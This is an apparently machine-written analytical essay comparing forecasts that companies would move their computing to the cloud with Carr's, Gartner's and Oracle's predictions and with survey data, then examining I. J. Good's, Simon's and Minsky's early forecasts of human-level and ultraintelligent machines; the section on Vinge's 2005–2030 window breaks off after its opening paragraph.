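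The 2005 article gave no deadline, saying only that the change would take years. If electricity is a guide, it could take a long time. In 1930, almost half a century after Edison opened his first central station in New York, private plants still produced a fifth of US electricity.

*IT in 2018* (Carr, 2008) was more specific. It described a world ten years ahead in which about six global companies ran the computing grids that most businesses used. In that world, companies rarely bought PCs for employees and ran specialised programs "sometimes in their own data centers but more often in the cloud". Carr warned that progress might well be slower, and expected companies to mix private and rented systems for the foreseeable future. By 2018 a handful of global suppliers dominated the market. The forecast about PCs failed, because companies were still buying them for their staff by the tens of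 millions.

### How much pooling saves

To illustrate the saving from pooling, suppose each of 100 firms needs 20 servers on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical swing in demand) of 10. To be safe, each firm buys enough for the average plus three standard deviations, or 50 servers. Together the firms own 5,000 servers and use 2,000 on average.

If one supplier serves all 100 firms and their busy times are unrelated, many of the swings cancel out. The standard deviation of total demand is then 10 × √100 = 100, not 10 × 100 = 1,000, so the supplier needs 2,000 + 3 × 100 = 2,300 servers to be equally safe. The saving is smaller if the firms tend to be busy at the same time, for instance because they all work office hours. The last line of the table assumes a correlation of 0.25 between any two firms' demand.

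| Arrangement | Servers needed | Average share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm owns its servers | 5,000 | 40% |
| One pool, unrelated demand | 2,300 | 87% |
| One pool, partly shared busy times | about 3,520 | 57% |

Most of the savings from pooling come with the first 100 firms. With unrelated demand, a pool of 1,000 firms needs about 2,095 servers for every 100 firms, only 9% fewer than the pool of 100. This matters for Carr's claim about large companies because a company that runs 100 different programs can pool them itself. By 2008, virtualization software had made this practical by letting programs share machines.

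Large companies were doing that. Hewlett-Packard was replacing 85 internal data centres with six, and IBM had already replaced 155 with seven. Carr described these projects as a step towards sharing between companies, which he said would have to follow once internal savings ran out. Slee thought they might be an alternative to such sharing. The example supports Slee on idle machines, though a giant supplier may still pay less for equipment, electricity and staff.

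*Cloud Computing and Electricity* gives evidence for both sides. One administrator could manage more than 1,000 servers in a very large data centre, compared with about 140 in a medium-sized one. But Intel used 85% of its servers for engineering calculations, and those servers were 90% busy, so even perfect pooling could have eliminated only a tenth of them.

### Where computing differs from electricity

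Critics also doubted that computing could become a uniform product. An appliance works the same whichever power station supplies the current, but a program written around one supplier's database may need rewriting to run on another's. In the 1890s the rotary converter let different kinds of electrical equipment join one grid, and Carr thought virtualization and common web standards would do the same for computing. *Cloud Computing and Electricity* argued that customers using several cloud suppliers had no equivalent of the converter and would not have one soon.

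The critics were closer to the truth. In *What we got wrong about the cloud* (2025), the former industry analyst Gordon Haff recalls that early projects assumed cloud services would be simple and similar. Instead, the large suppliers developed "an astonishing array of differentiated services". Some software makes it easier to move between suppliers, but customers have never been able to switch as freely as they can with electricity. Enthusiasts also imagined programs moving between clouds as prices changed, but Haff finds that very few do so even from month to month.

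Moving the data is part of the difficulty. Sending 100 terabytes of records at one gigabit per second would take more than nine days. Suppliers often charge for data that leaves their systems, which makes it cheaper to keep new programs beside the old data. A company that knows this in advance has a reason to hesitate before putting its data with a supplier.

Distance also slows some programs down. Signals travel through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a request to a data centre 2,000 kilometres away takes at least 20 milliseconds for the round trip. Someone reading email will not notice the delay, but a program that must make 100 requests one after another waits at least two seconds. Share traders compete over far shorter delays, so they put their computers as close as they can to the exchange. Haff adds that shops and factories with many sensors often process data on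 the spot because sending all of it away is slow or expensive.

The law restricts where some data may go. Mark Burgess, a professor of system administration in Oslo, was early to raise this issue. In *the cloud minders* (Burgess 2009), he asked whether data would be legal in the country where it was stored, and who could force the supplier to hand it over. He also argued that a cloud company resembles a bank more than a power station, because customers leave something valuable there and may lose their records if it fails, whereas a power company's failure interrupts their supply for a while. According to Haff, customers now worry less about the security of the large clouds than they did at first, but more about which government has authority over their data.

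Burgess went further and predicted that the cloud would win only a moderate share of the market, partly because suppliers were running it as a sideline with spare machines. That reason stopped applying when Amazon's sideline became one of its main sources of profit. The claim that the cloud is cheaper has also weakened. Haff observes that the promise of cheaper computing "often rings hollow" for companies with predictable workloads, because they can keep their own servers busy. New companies and those with sudden peaks in demand have more to gain from renting.

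Platformonomics' *Book Review*, a 2008 response to *The Big Switch*, objected that Carr hedged his prediction. He called the change a revolution but allowed that it might take decades and that local computers might keep working alongside the cloud. The review also noted that the book did not mention the failure of the application service providers (ASPs), the most recent test of the idea. But Carr's 2005 article had mentioned the struggles of hosting firms after the dot-com crash and compared the survivors to the first small power stations.

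### Carr's reviews of his own forecast

When Carr reprinted the article in 2015, he admitted getting "plenty of things wrong", without listing them, but judged it "fundamentally on target". His main evidence was that Amazon had just published the first results for its cloud business. Without that business, he noted, the company would have lost money that quarter. The results show that renting computing had become a large industry. But Carr's 2005 test was whether suppliers had taken over all of a company's computing, which Amazon's sales do not measure.

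One reader told Carr that solar panels were breaking up the central power system and that computing would follow. Carr doubted it. He replied that electricity is much the same wherever it comes from, while information becomes more valuable when people can exchange it easily, which strengthens central supply. In his view, customers choose a service such as Facebook or Salesforce largely because it lets them share data, and the supplier gains from holding that data and making it hard for customers to leave.

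Nicholas Carr returned to the subject in *The Big Switch* (2018), on his blog Rough Type. Sceptics had said in 2008 that programs running in distant data centres would be too slow to replace those on PCs and company servers, and he thought events had proved them wrong. He wrote that network delay had "evaporated", which was an overstatement. Delay had stopped being a barrier for most office software, but it still keeps some computing close to its users.

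Carr began the book believing that central supply would make computing power available to everyone, as the grid had done with electricity, but he changed his mind while writing it. A company that centralises computing also gains control over information, and he came to think the owners of the data centres would be "our overseers" rather than faceless utilities.

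## Forecasts that companies would stop owning computers, 2012 to 2025

Nicholas Carr compared computing with electricity but set no firm deadline for the end of company data centres. Between 2010 and 2018, Mark Hurd, co-chief executive of Oracle, and the research firm Gartner did set deadlines. All of those deadlines have passed, and companies still own many computers. How late the forecasts are depends on whether the figures used count firms, workloads, buildings or money.

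### Gartner's forecast for 2012

In January 2010 Gartner forecast that 20% of businesses would own no IT assets by 2012. Microsoft's *Gartner Highlights Key Predictions for IT Organizations and Users in 2010* gives Gartner's reasons as virtualization, cloud services, and employees using their own PCs on company networks. According to IT World Canada's *Gartner releases 2010 end user predictions*, "IT assets" meant the PCs on people's desks as well as the equipment in data centres. Leslie Fiering, a Gartner vice-president, said some small and medium-sized firms already expected staff to bring their own PCs to work.

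A firm whose staff bring their own laptops owns fewer computers, but the laptops are still in the office and no computing has moved to the cloud. Gartner (2010) accepted in its summary report that hardware would still be needed. It expected PC sales to shift towards individuals and server sales towards cloud suppliers, and laid-off hardware specialists to compete for fewer jobs.

There seems to be no count of firms that owned no IT assets in 2012. The nearest evidence is from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, which found that only 17.8% of EU enterprises paid for any cloud service in 2014, two years after Gartner's deadline (BTA, *Bulgaria Records Lowest Share of Enterprises Using Paid Cloud Computing Services*, 2026). Most of those firms would have had PCs too, so the share that owned no IT assets must have been far below 20%.

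Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees and does not count free services as paid ones. A one-person consultancy with a personal laptop and a free email account would have met Gartner's definition. A market trader with no computer would also have met it. If such traders count, the forecast may have been true before Gartner made it, but it failed as a forecast about firms that need computers.

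### Two forecasts for 2025

In 2015 Hurd told Oracle's annual conference that 80% of production applications, the programs companies use to run their daily business, would be in the cloud by 2025. He estimated that about 25% were there already, according to The Register's *Oracle's Hurd mentality*. He also predicted that by 2025 companies would keep all their data in the cloud and do all their software development and testing there (DBTA, 2015). A year later he added that the number of corporate data centres would fall by 80% and that cloud computing would take 80% of IT budgets.

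Oracle had a commercial interest in the move to the cloud, as it was rewriting its software to run there and trying to catch up with Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). SiliconANGLE's *Oracle CEO Mark Hurd predicts sweeping, costly move to the cloud* (2016) put Oracle's cloud revenue at a little under $1 billion a quarter, against nearly $3 billion for AWS. The Register observed that Hurd used each of his 2015 predictions to promote an Oracle product. He predicted, for example, that two suppliers would share 80% of the market for rented applications, and that Oracle would be one of them.

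Hurd also said that companies would mix owned and rented computing for a long time, and that on-premises systems would still exist in ten years. This prediction also suited Oracle, which sold the same software for both. Jean Bozman, an analyst at Hurwitz & Associates, told SiliconANGLE that Hurd was right about the direction but the change would probably take longer.

In Gartner's second forecast, Cappuccio (2018, *Gartner opinion*) wrote that 80% of enterprises would have shut their traditional data centre by 2025, up from 10% at the time. Gartner had less at stake than Oracle because it did not sell computing, but it did sell advice to managers facing this kind of change.

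The forecast was weaker than it sounded, because a company could fulfil it and still own all its computers. Moore (2019), who repeated the forecast for Gartner a year later, explained that companies often replaced a traditional data centre with colocation, which means installing their own machines in a building whose owner rents out space, power and cooling. Cappuccio also described the traditional data centre as becoming a "legacy holding area" for systems that had to stay or were cheaper to keep, which is hard to reconcile with shutting it.

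### Where companies ran their workloads

The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, asks companies each year where they run their workloads. In its seventh annual survey, 65% of workloads ran in companies' own data centres, unchanged since 2014, according to Mission Critical. By spring 2025 the share had fallen to 45%, as APMdigest (2025) reported. Hurd's forecast required a fall to 20% or less, so companies had made less than half of the change he expected.

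The next survey, *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), came after the deadline. It reported 46% of workloads in third-party sites, 44% in companies' own data centres and 10% in server rooms and cupboards. Companies therefore still ran 54% of workloads in-house, although Donnellan and colleagues note, under the heading "Most corporate IT is off premises", that third-party sites had overtaken company data centres for the first time. The third-party figure also includes colocation, where the customer usually owns the machines. Even if all third-party work counted as cloud, the total would be 34 percentage points short of Hurd's 80%.

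The same surveys are evidence against Gartner's second forecast. In 2025, the average share of workloads that firms ran in their own data centres was 45%. If 80% of firms had no data centre of their own, that average could be no higher than 20%, even if the remaining firms ran everything in theirs.

Some of that gap may come from the sample. Uptime surveys people who own or run data centres, and a company that had closed its only one would be less likely to answer. Respondents also give rough estimates that ignore the size of each workload. But most companies that kept their data centres were enlarging them. Uptime Institute's *As capacity demands surge, operators rethink cloud strategies* (2026) reports that each year from 2021 to 2025, 58% to 67% of these companies said their own capacity was growing, and no more than 13% said it was shrinking. When asked why it was growing, 55% mentioned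 growth in ordinary applications and storage, apart from AI.

Hurd's forecast about the number of data centres is harder to check, because a company can merge its sites and keep the same capacity, as Hewlett-Packard did. Still, 27% of the respondents to Uptime's 2026 survey worked in data centres more than 15 years old. Donnellan and colleagues explain that strong demand, expensive equipment and long delivery times encourage operators to keep old sites open. An 80% fall in the number of sites is very unlikely under those conditions.

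As a rough estimate from the surveys, Hurd's forecast was too early by at least six years, and possibly by several decades. The share of workloads in corporate data centres, excluding server rooms and small sites close to users, fell from 58% in 2020 to 38% in 2026, or 3.3 points a year. At that pace it would reach 20% in late 2031. Companies expect a slower change, with third-party sites gaining only two points by 2028. At one point a year, those sites would not reach 80% until 2060, and Donnellan and colleagues say companies have often overestimated how much work they will move.

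Worries about handing work to outsiders have grown even as the cloud has become more familiar. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of respondents who called data security an obstacle to using the cloud rose from 60% to 68%, and the share who mentioned regulation rose from 44% to 55%.

### Firms that pay for some cloud service

The cloud looks more successful in Eurostat's figures. The share of EU enterprises that pay for a cloud service rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 45.3% in 2023 and 52.7% in 2025, according to BTA and the Cyprus Mail (2026). Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts the share at 85% for large businesses and 52% for small and medium-sized ones.

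A firm counts as a cloud user even if it rents only email, the service that firms rent most. Of the EU enterprises that paid for cloud services in 2025, 85.2% used them for email, 71.7% for office software such as word processing, and only 28.2% for computing power to run their own software. Because 52.7% of all EU enterprises paid for cloud services, about 15% of the total, or roughly one in seven, rented computers in the way that Sun and Amazon had first offered them. The rest might have owned every machine that ran their own programs.

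### Shares of the world's data-centre capacity

The market researcher Synergy Research Group measures equipment instead of customers. Its *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* puts on-premises data centres at 56% of the world's capacity in 2018 and 32% at the end of 2025, by which time the hyperscalers' share had risen to 48%.

The on-premises share could have fallen this far without any company data centres closing. Suppose the world had 100 units of capacity in 2018, 56 of them on company premises. If those 56 units were still there at the end of 2025 and made up 32% of the total, the total would have grown to 56 ÷ 0.32 = 175 units.

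That is close to what happened. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* that on-premises capacity had stayed "somewhat constant" and was now growing because companies were installing AI equipment. He also expected hyperscalers to have 14 times as much capacity in 2031 as in 2018. His forecast and the shares Synergy projects for 2031 are enough to extend the example.

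| Units of capacity (2018 total = 100) | 2018 | End of 2025, if on-premises stayed flat | 2031, from Synergy's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| On company premises | 56 | 56 | about 87 |
| Colocation | 22 | 35 | about 64 |
| Hyperscalers | 22 | 84 | 308 |
| Total | 100 | 175 | about 460 |

If Synergy is right, the on-premises share will drop to 19% by 2031, but companies will have over 50% more on-premises capacity than they had in 2018. A reader could conclude from the share alone that Hurd and Gartner were only a few years early, or from the capacity alone that they were wrong about the direction.

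The hyperscalers' total also includes a great deal of computing that customers never moved to the cloud. Synergy counts the data centres of search engines, social networks, online shops and games companies along with those of cloud suppliers. When Google enlarges its search engine or Meta adds servers for Facebook, the on-premises share falls even if no other company has moved its computing to the cloud.

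### What Amazon's executives say

AWS's leaders stress how much work has yet to move to the cloud, even though the company would gain from presenting the cloud as the normal choice. Chief executive Matt Garman said in a mid-2026 Platformer interview, *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, that "the vast majority of workloads still run on-prem", 20 years after the business began. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2026 that about 85% of the world's IT spending was still on-premises. He expected the proportions to "flip in the next 10 to 20 years" (Gerut, 2026, *Amazon’s Andy Jassy sees a $1 trillion cloud*), which would move most spending to the cloud between 2036 and 2046.

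Jassy and Garman both had a reason to choose high figures, because AWS can still win the work that has not moved yet. Jassy was explaining to investors why AWS might one day take in $1 trillion a year. Uptime's 54% also doesn't support Garman's "vast majority", although Uptime's figure comes only from companies' own estimates.

Jassy's 85% must cover much more than servers, including things such as software, support and networks. AWS was taking in $169 billion a year. Even if AWS were the only cloud supplier in the world and that sum made up the other 15%, on-premises spending would be about $960 billion, far more than companies spend on their own servers. A company can run a third of its workloads in the cloud and still spend most of its IT budget elsewhere, so Jassy's 85% does not contradict Synergy's 32%.

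Some organisations have done what Gartner predicted. The PGA Tour, which runs professional golf tournaments in the United States, used to truck its own servers from course to course. Gerut reports that when the tour opened a new headquarters about five years ago, it installed no fixed computing equipment there and moved its systems to AWS. Amazon sponsors the tour, so this is a favourable example.

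In December 2026 Amazon also began offering Anthropic's Claude models on equipment that it installs and runs inside customers' own data centres, with the customer providing space and power. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), this is partly for governments and regulated industries that must keep certain data on their premises. A bank that takes up the offer keeps its data centre open, which counts against Gartner's 2018 forecast. But because Amazon runs the machines, the bank has also given up much of the work that Carr thought companies would hand over. Surveys of where workloads run will not record that handover.

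### Extending Eurostat's figures

New products often spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first, speeds up when there are many users to copy and many non-users left to persuade, and slows again when few non-users remain. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year. The following calculation fits a logistic curve to Eurostat's figures as an illustration, not a forecast.

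In 2014 the ratio was 17.8 ÷ 82.2 = 0.217. In 2025 it was 52.7 ÷ 47.3 = 1.114, about 5.1 times as high, which works out at growth of 16% a year over 11 years. As a formula, with t for the number of years since 2014, the share of enterprises that pay for cloud services is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.53 − 0.149t)).

For 2023 the formula gives 45.3%, the same as Eurostat's actual figure. It reaches 80% around 2034 and 90% around 2039.

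The match for 2023 is weak evidence for the curve, because almost any smooth curve would come close to the figure for a year so near 2025. A straight line between the 2014 and 2025 figures gives 46.4% for 2023 and also reaches 80% around 2034. The forecast depends more on the assumption that every firm will eventually pay for a cloud service. If the curve levels off at 90% instead of 100%, it gives 45.7% for 2023 and does not reach 80% until about 2036. If it levels off at 80%, it approaches that figure but never reaches it.

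It is unclear from national figures where the share will level off. Finland had reached 79.2% by 2025, so a high level is possible. But Bulgaria was at 17.8%, the same as the EU as a whole in 2014, and had gained only 0.3 points in two years. In Cyprus the share fell slightly, from 52.9% in 2023 to 51.4% in 2025.

The EU aims for 75% of companies to use cloud services, big-data analysis or AI by 2030. The curve gives about 70% for cloud services alone that year, so the EU could meet its goal if enough of the other firms use AI or big-data analysis. Even at 80%, the cloud would be universal only in the weakest sense.

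### Work that moves back

Companies also move work out of the public cloud, which the industry calls repatriation. Recent surveys make this sound widespread. Cloudian (2026) reported that 75% of 212 senior IT managers had moved at least some workloads out of the public cloud in the previous two years, and that 89% planned to expand their on-premises equipment. Virtualization Review (2026) described a survey by the software company Cloudera in which 66% had moved AI workloads back to their own premises or a private cloud within a year. Cisco's *The AI Infrastructure Report* (2026) gives 60% for AI workloads moved back on-premises.

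All three companies sell products to customers who keep their own computers. Cloudian makes storage systems, Cisco makes networking equipment and servers, and Cloudera's software runs in private data centres as well as in public clouds. Cisco's own data also show that companies expect a slight shift towards the public cloud.

Firms with less at stake report lower but still high figures. The analyst firm 451 Research surveyed more than 600 respondents in 2021 and found that 48% had moved a workload away from a hyperscaler's public cloud in the previous year. In late 2025, the Uptime Institute found that 40% of companies with their own data centres had moved a production application out of the public cloud within a year, a level it described as steady.

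These surveys count every company that moved any work out of the cloud, and 451 Research warned readers not to conclude that nearly half of all workloads had left. Suppose 100 companies have 100 workloads each, and in one year 40 of them each move one workload out of the cloud while the other 60 each move two in. A survey would correctly report that 40% of companies had moved work back, but only 40 of the 10,000 workloads would have left the cloud. Another 120 would have entered it, for a net gain of 80.

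More workloads also seem to be moving to outside suppliers than back, since the share in third-party sites has continued to rise in Uptime's surveys. Moves back to company premises can therefore explain only a small part of why Hurd and Gartner were wrong, and most of the workloads still there in 2025 had probably never left.

The move to the cloud may be slowing. Uptime found that fewer companies moved applications into the public cloud in 2025 than in 2024, while moves out stayed level. European politics could slow it further, because some customers and regulators there do not trust American suppliers with sensitive data. This distrust has had a limited effect so far. Netzwoche's *Die Public Cloud ist noch lange nicht am Ende* (2026) cites a study by the research firm SlashData, which found that withdrawals from public clouds are less common than the debate about digital sovereignty suggests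 and that European companies still rely on public clouds.

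## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, due by 2000

Hurd's and Gartner's forecasts came partly true, because companies moved some of their work to the cloud. I. J. Good's best-known forecast could not come partly true. He thought someone would probably build a machine far more intelligent than any person by the end of 2000, and nobody did.

Good was a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. His forecast appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which he based on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963.

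### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

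Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He had given a reason in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would cost many times more, but one equal to the baby Isaac Newton would cost only slightly more again.

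The argument depends on seven premises, some of which Good left unstated. Four concern whether an intelligence explosion can happen:

1. A machine can have every intellectual ability that a human brain has.
2. Machine intelligence has no ceiling at or just above the human level.
3. A machine that is better than people at all intellectual work is also better at designing machines.
4. Each improved machine can find further improvements that are large enough to keep the process going.

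The other three concern when it will happen:

5. Before 2000, engineers can build hardware as powerful as a brain at a price someone will pay.
6. Before 2000, researchers can work out how to connect and train that hardware.
7. Going from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence takes little extra time or money.

The first four premises could all be true even though the machine did not arrive by 2000. In that case, at least one of the premises about timing must be false.

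A missed date can be evidence that the machine is impossible. Suppose a reader in 1965 gave an 80% chance that an ultraintelligent machine was possible, and a 65% chance that it would arrive by 2000 if it was. The chance of its arriving by 2000 was then 0.80 × 0.65 = 52%. When 2000 ends without the machine, that outcome is ruled out, leaving 28% for "possible but late" and 20% for "impossible". The chance that the machine is possible therefore falls to 28 ÷ 48, or 58%. But if the reader then learns that computers had been far too slow, the chance returns to nearly 80%, because no machine would have appeared by 2000 whether or not one was possible.

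The fourth premise was the hardest to test in the 1960s, when no machine could do useful design work of this kind. AI companies now try to measure how much their models speed up the companies' own research.

### The artificial brain

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. Such a network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. A teacher would train it through rewards and corrections, much as people train a child.

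Good based his account of how the network would think on the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory, in which a word or familiar idea corresponds to an "assembly", a large group of brain cells that are active together for up to half a second. Good added that when an assembly breaks up, smaller groups within it typically stay active for about ten seconds. These "subassemblies", together with new information from the senses, help determine which assembly comes next.

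His example was a man who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. The man cannot work out the next digit from the last one alone, because each digit appears many times with different successors. But the six digits 415926 are enough to identify the next one, 5. If traces of the last six digits are still active in his brain, they can help him recall the next.

Good also thought the machine would need to work with meanings to save space. If people can express each idea in a hundred ways, a machine that stores sentences needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to connect two ideas, while one that stores meanings needs a single link.

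The hardware would have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. Good put the human cerebral cortex at about five billion nerve cells, each with thousands of connections. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, about a million times the rate of the brain. These figures allow a rough estimate of the computing power he was trying to match. With 1,000 connections per cell and one operation per connection at each pulse, the cortex performs

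5 billion × 1,000 × 1,000 = 5 quadrillion operations a second.

A processor that did a billion operations a second would be five million times too slow. This fits Good's guess that only a machine with millions of parallel units could compete with the brain's powers of recall. He suggested linking the units by tiny radio transmitters and receivers, tuned more closely to each other where the connection was stronger.

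Simulating a whole brain at $10 per artificial neuron would cost about $100 billion. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million (then $280 million), so the price had to fall by a factor of more than 350. He gave the date of 2000 as an opinion.

I. J. Good correctly predicted several features of later machines. Today's leading AI systems are very large neural networks that run on highly parallel chips and are especially good at language. But they do not use radio links and are not based on Hebb's assemblies.

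### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The prediction is usually dated to 1965, when he published *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser dates the passage to 1960, and *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, an annotated reading list, treats the book as a version of a work from the early 1960s. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985.

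Simon's prediction required machines to match people at both physical and intellectual work, while Good's required them to far surpass the cleverest person at intellectual work alone. Simon also gave no odds that his prediction would come true.

He did not expect such machines to put everyone out of work, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or clear one ditch, while a worker can check 10 invoices or clear half a ditch. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up checking 100 invoices for each ditch it clears, while the worker gives up checking only 20. So it makes sense to leave the ditches to the worker.

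In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) studied a 1960 essay in which Simon applied this reasoning to the economy of 1985. Simon expected people to keep their advantage in flexible problem-solving, using their senses and hands, and walking over rough ground. Langlois judged that these predictions had held up "remarkably well", and they had, but partly because machines in 1985 could not do much of this work at any price. The technological forecast did not come true by either deadline.

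Simon had already set a shorter deadline in a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes their claim that machines would handle the full range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future". They also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

### What Marvin Minsky predicted

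*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), the *Life* magazine article containing the disputed quotation, is poor evidence of what Marvin Minsky thought. In Darrach's version, the machine would arrive in three to eight years and reach genius level within a few more months. Darrach adds that other researchers commonly said "give us 15 years".

Muehlhauser collected the evidence against the quotation. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he said the quotation was "made up". Darrach opens with an eyewitness account of the robot Shakey pushing a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of the scientists on the project, said his team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Minsky could also have misremembered his earlier views, and Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal.

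Minsky's undisputed statements were also optimistic. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast failed between 1992 and 1997.

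### Too little computing power

The fastest computer of 1965, the Control Data 6600, performed about three million operations a second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom put the best speed available in the late 1990s at 1.5 trillion and noted that the US government had ordered a machine twice as fast for $94 million. By the end of 2000, an IBM machine called ASCI White could perform about five trillion.

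AI companies rarely publish the size of their largest training runs. A reasonable round estimate for a very large one in 2026 is 10²⁷ operations in total, though the true number could be several times higher or lower.

| Year | Computer | Operations a second | Compared with the cortex, on Good's figures | Time needed for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Control Data 6600 | 3 million | Less than a billionth | About 10 trillion years |
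| 2000 | ASCI White | 5 trillion | A thousandth | About 6 million years |
| 2026 | Machines for one large training run | 10²⁰ | 20,000 times as much | About 4 months |

The comparison is rough because AI training uses less precise arithmetic than the tests used to rate scientific computers, but the gaps are too large for this to matter much. By Good's figures, no computer matched the cortex until 2011, when the fastest machines first passed five quadrillion operations a second. He was also too optimistic about speed. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million pulses a second, and desktop processors did not reach a billion until 2000.

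Some early researchers thought they already had nearly enough computing power. In 1961 Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704.

### No method for learning from large data

More powerful computers would not have been enough to build Good's machine. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. The artificial networks of the time had a few thousand neurons at most. Shannon expected no spectacular results from this line of research for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in understanding the brain.

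In Good's scheme, a connection that had helped make a neuron fire would sometimes become one step stronger, and an idle connection would sometimes become weaker. This strengthens busy connections, which are not necessarily the ones that lead to right answers. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts each one accordingly.

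It also needs a lot of data. Good estimated that a person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, an amount computers could already store. At ten words each, that is 100 million words. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, or 150,000 times as much. No such collection existed in digital form in 1965, and the web had only begun to supply one by 2000.

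### Perception and common sense

Many researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed that chess contained the essence of intelligent behaviour, and that a program that mastered it would solve most of the problem of building an intelligent machine. But chess turned out to be easier for computers than things that small children do without effort. As early as 1961, Shannon had named pattern recognition, judgement and insight as unusually difficult for computers.

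Shakey knew about 100 words of English and, according to a later historian of AI, could barely get along a straight corridor. Darrach quotes the MIT researcher Seymour Papert as saying that a machine needed a page of instructions to understand that Mary, who had a little lamb, did not eat it for lunch. The wording may be unreliable, given Darrach's record, but it was hard to give machines common sense. People rarely write down facts that everyone knows, and programmers could not list them all.

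Good's comparison with the lizard suggests that he understood part of this. If evolution spent nearly all its time on abilities that animals share, those abilities are probably the hardest to reproduce in a machine. He still expected researchers to progress from a lizard's intelligence to Newton's by 1978.

### Funding cuts

Governments cut funding for AI research when early promises failed. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to do so soon. The US government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks had severe limits, and funding for neural-network research almost stopped. The US defence research agency reduced its AI funding around 1973. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British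 government to end its support for AI research at all but two universities.

According to Muehlhauser, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, by contrast, considered the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of practical applications kept overall funding up. Much of that money went to expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders.

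The cuts hurt neural networks, the approach Good had expected to work, and may have delayed better training methods by some years. They cannot explain most of the delay because, by the simple estimate of the cortex above, even a well-funded laboratory in 1985 would have had computers more than a million times too slow.

### Odds and calibration

Good called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000. He was a Bayesian statistician, so he treated his beliefs as probabilities and revised them as evidence came in. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small probability so that evidence could change his mind.

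If "more probable than not" meant 60%, Good gave himself a 40% chance of being wrong. His Brier score would be 0.36, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50%. We can't tell much from one result about whether he was well calibrated, meaning whether things he called 60% likely happen about 60% of the time.

His other forecasts are harder to defend. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within a century. That gives a range of 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. The ranges show how sure he was about the date, but the forecasts are not separate failures because they all depended on much the same invention.

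Even if ChatGPT, released in 2022, counts as a really useful artificial brain, it took 63 years, more than twice the top of Good's 1959 range. The wait for an ultraintelligent machine has already lasted 67 years, because the AI systems of December 2026 surpass the best people at some intellectual work but not all. That is about 20 years multiplied by 1½ three times. Suppose Good's uncertainty followed a bell curve measured in multiples instead of years. A wait at least this long should then happen about once in 50 cases if he meant a 50% chance that the date would fall within his range, or about once in 700 if he meant a chance of about two in three. Good was therefore probably too confident about the timing. Vinge, who quoted Good's definition in 1993, chose a later and wider window, from 2005 to 2030.

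In his 1962 essay, Good wrote that his expectations might be wrong and that people might have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval", a phrase that fairly describes the search engines of 2000.

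## Vernor Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

When Vernor Vinge presented his paper at a NASA symposium in March 1993, Good's deadline was less than eight years away and no machine was close to meeting it. Vinge accepted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion but allowed much more time. As of December 2026, his window for greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has four years left.

### From faster hardware to greater intelligence

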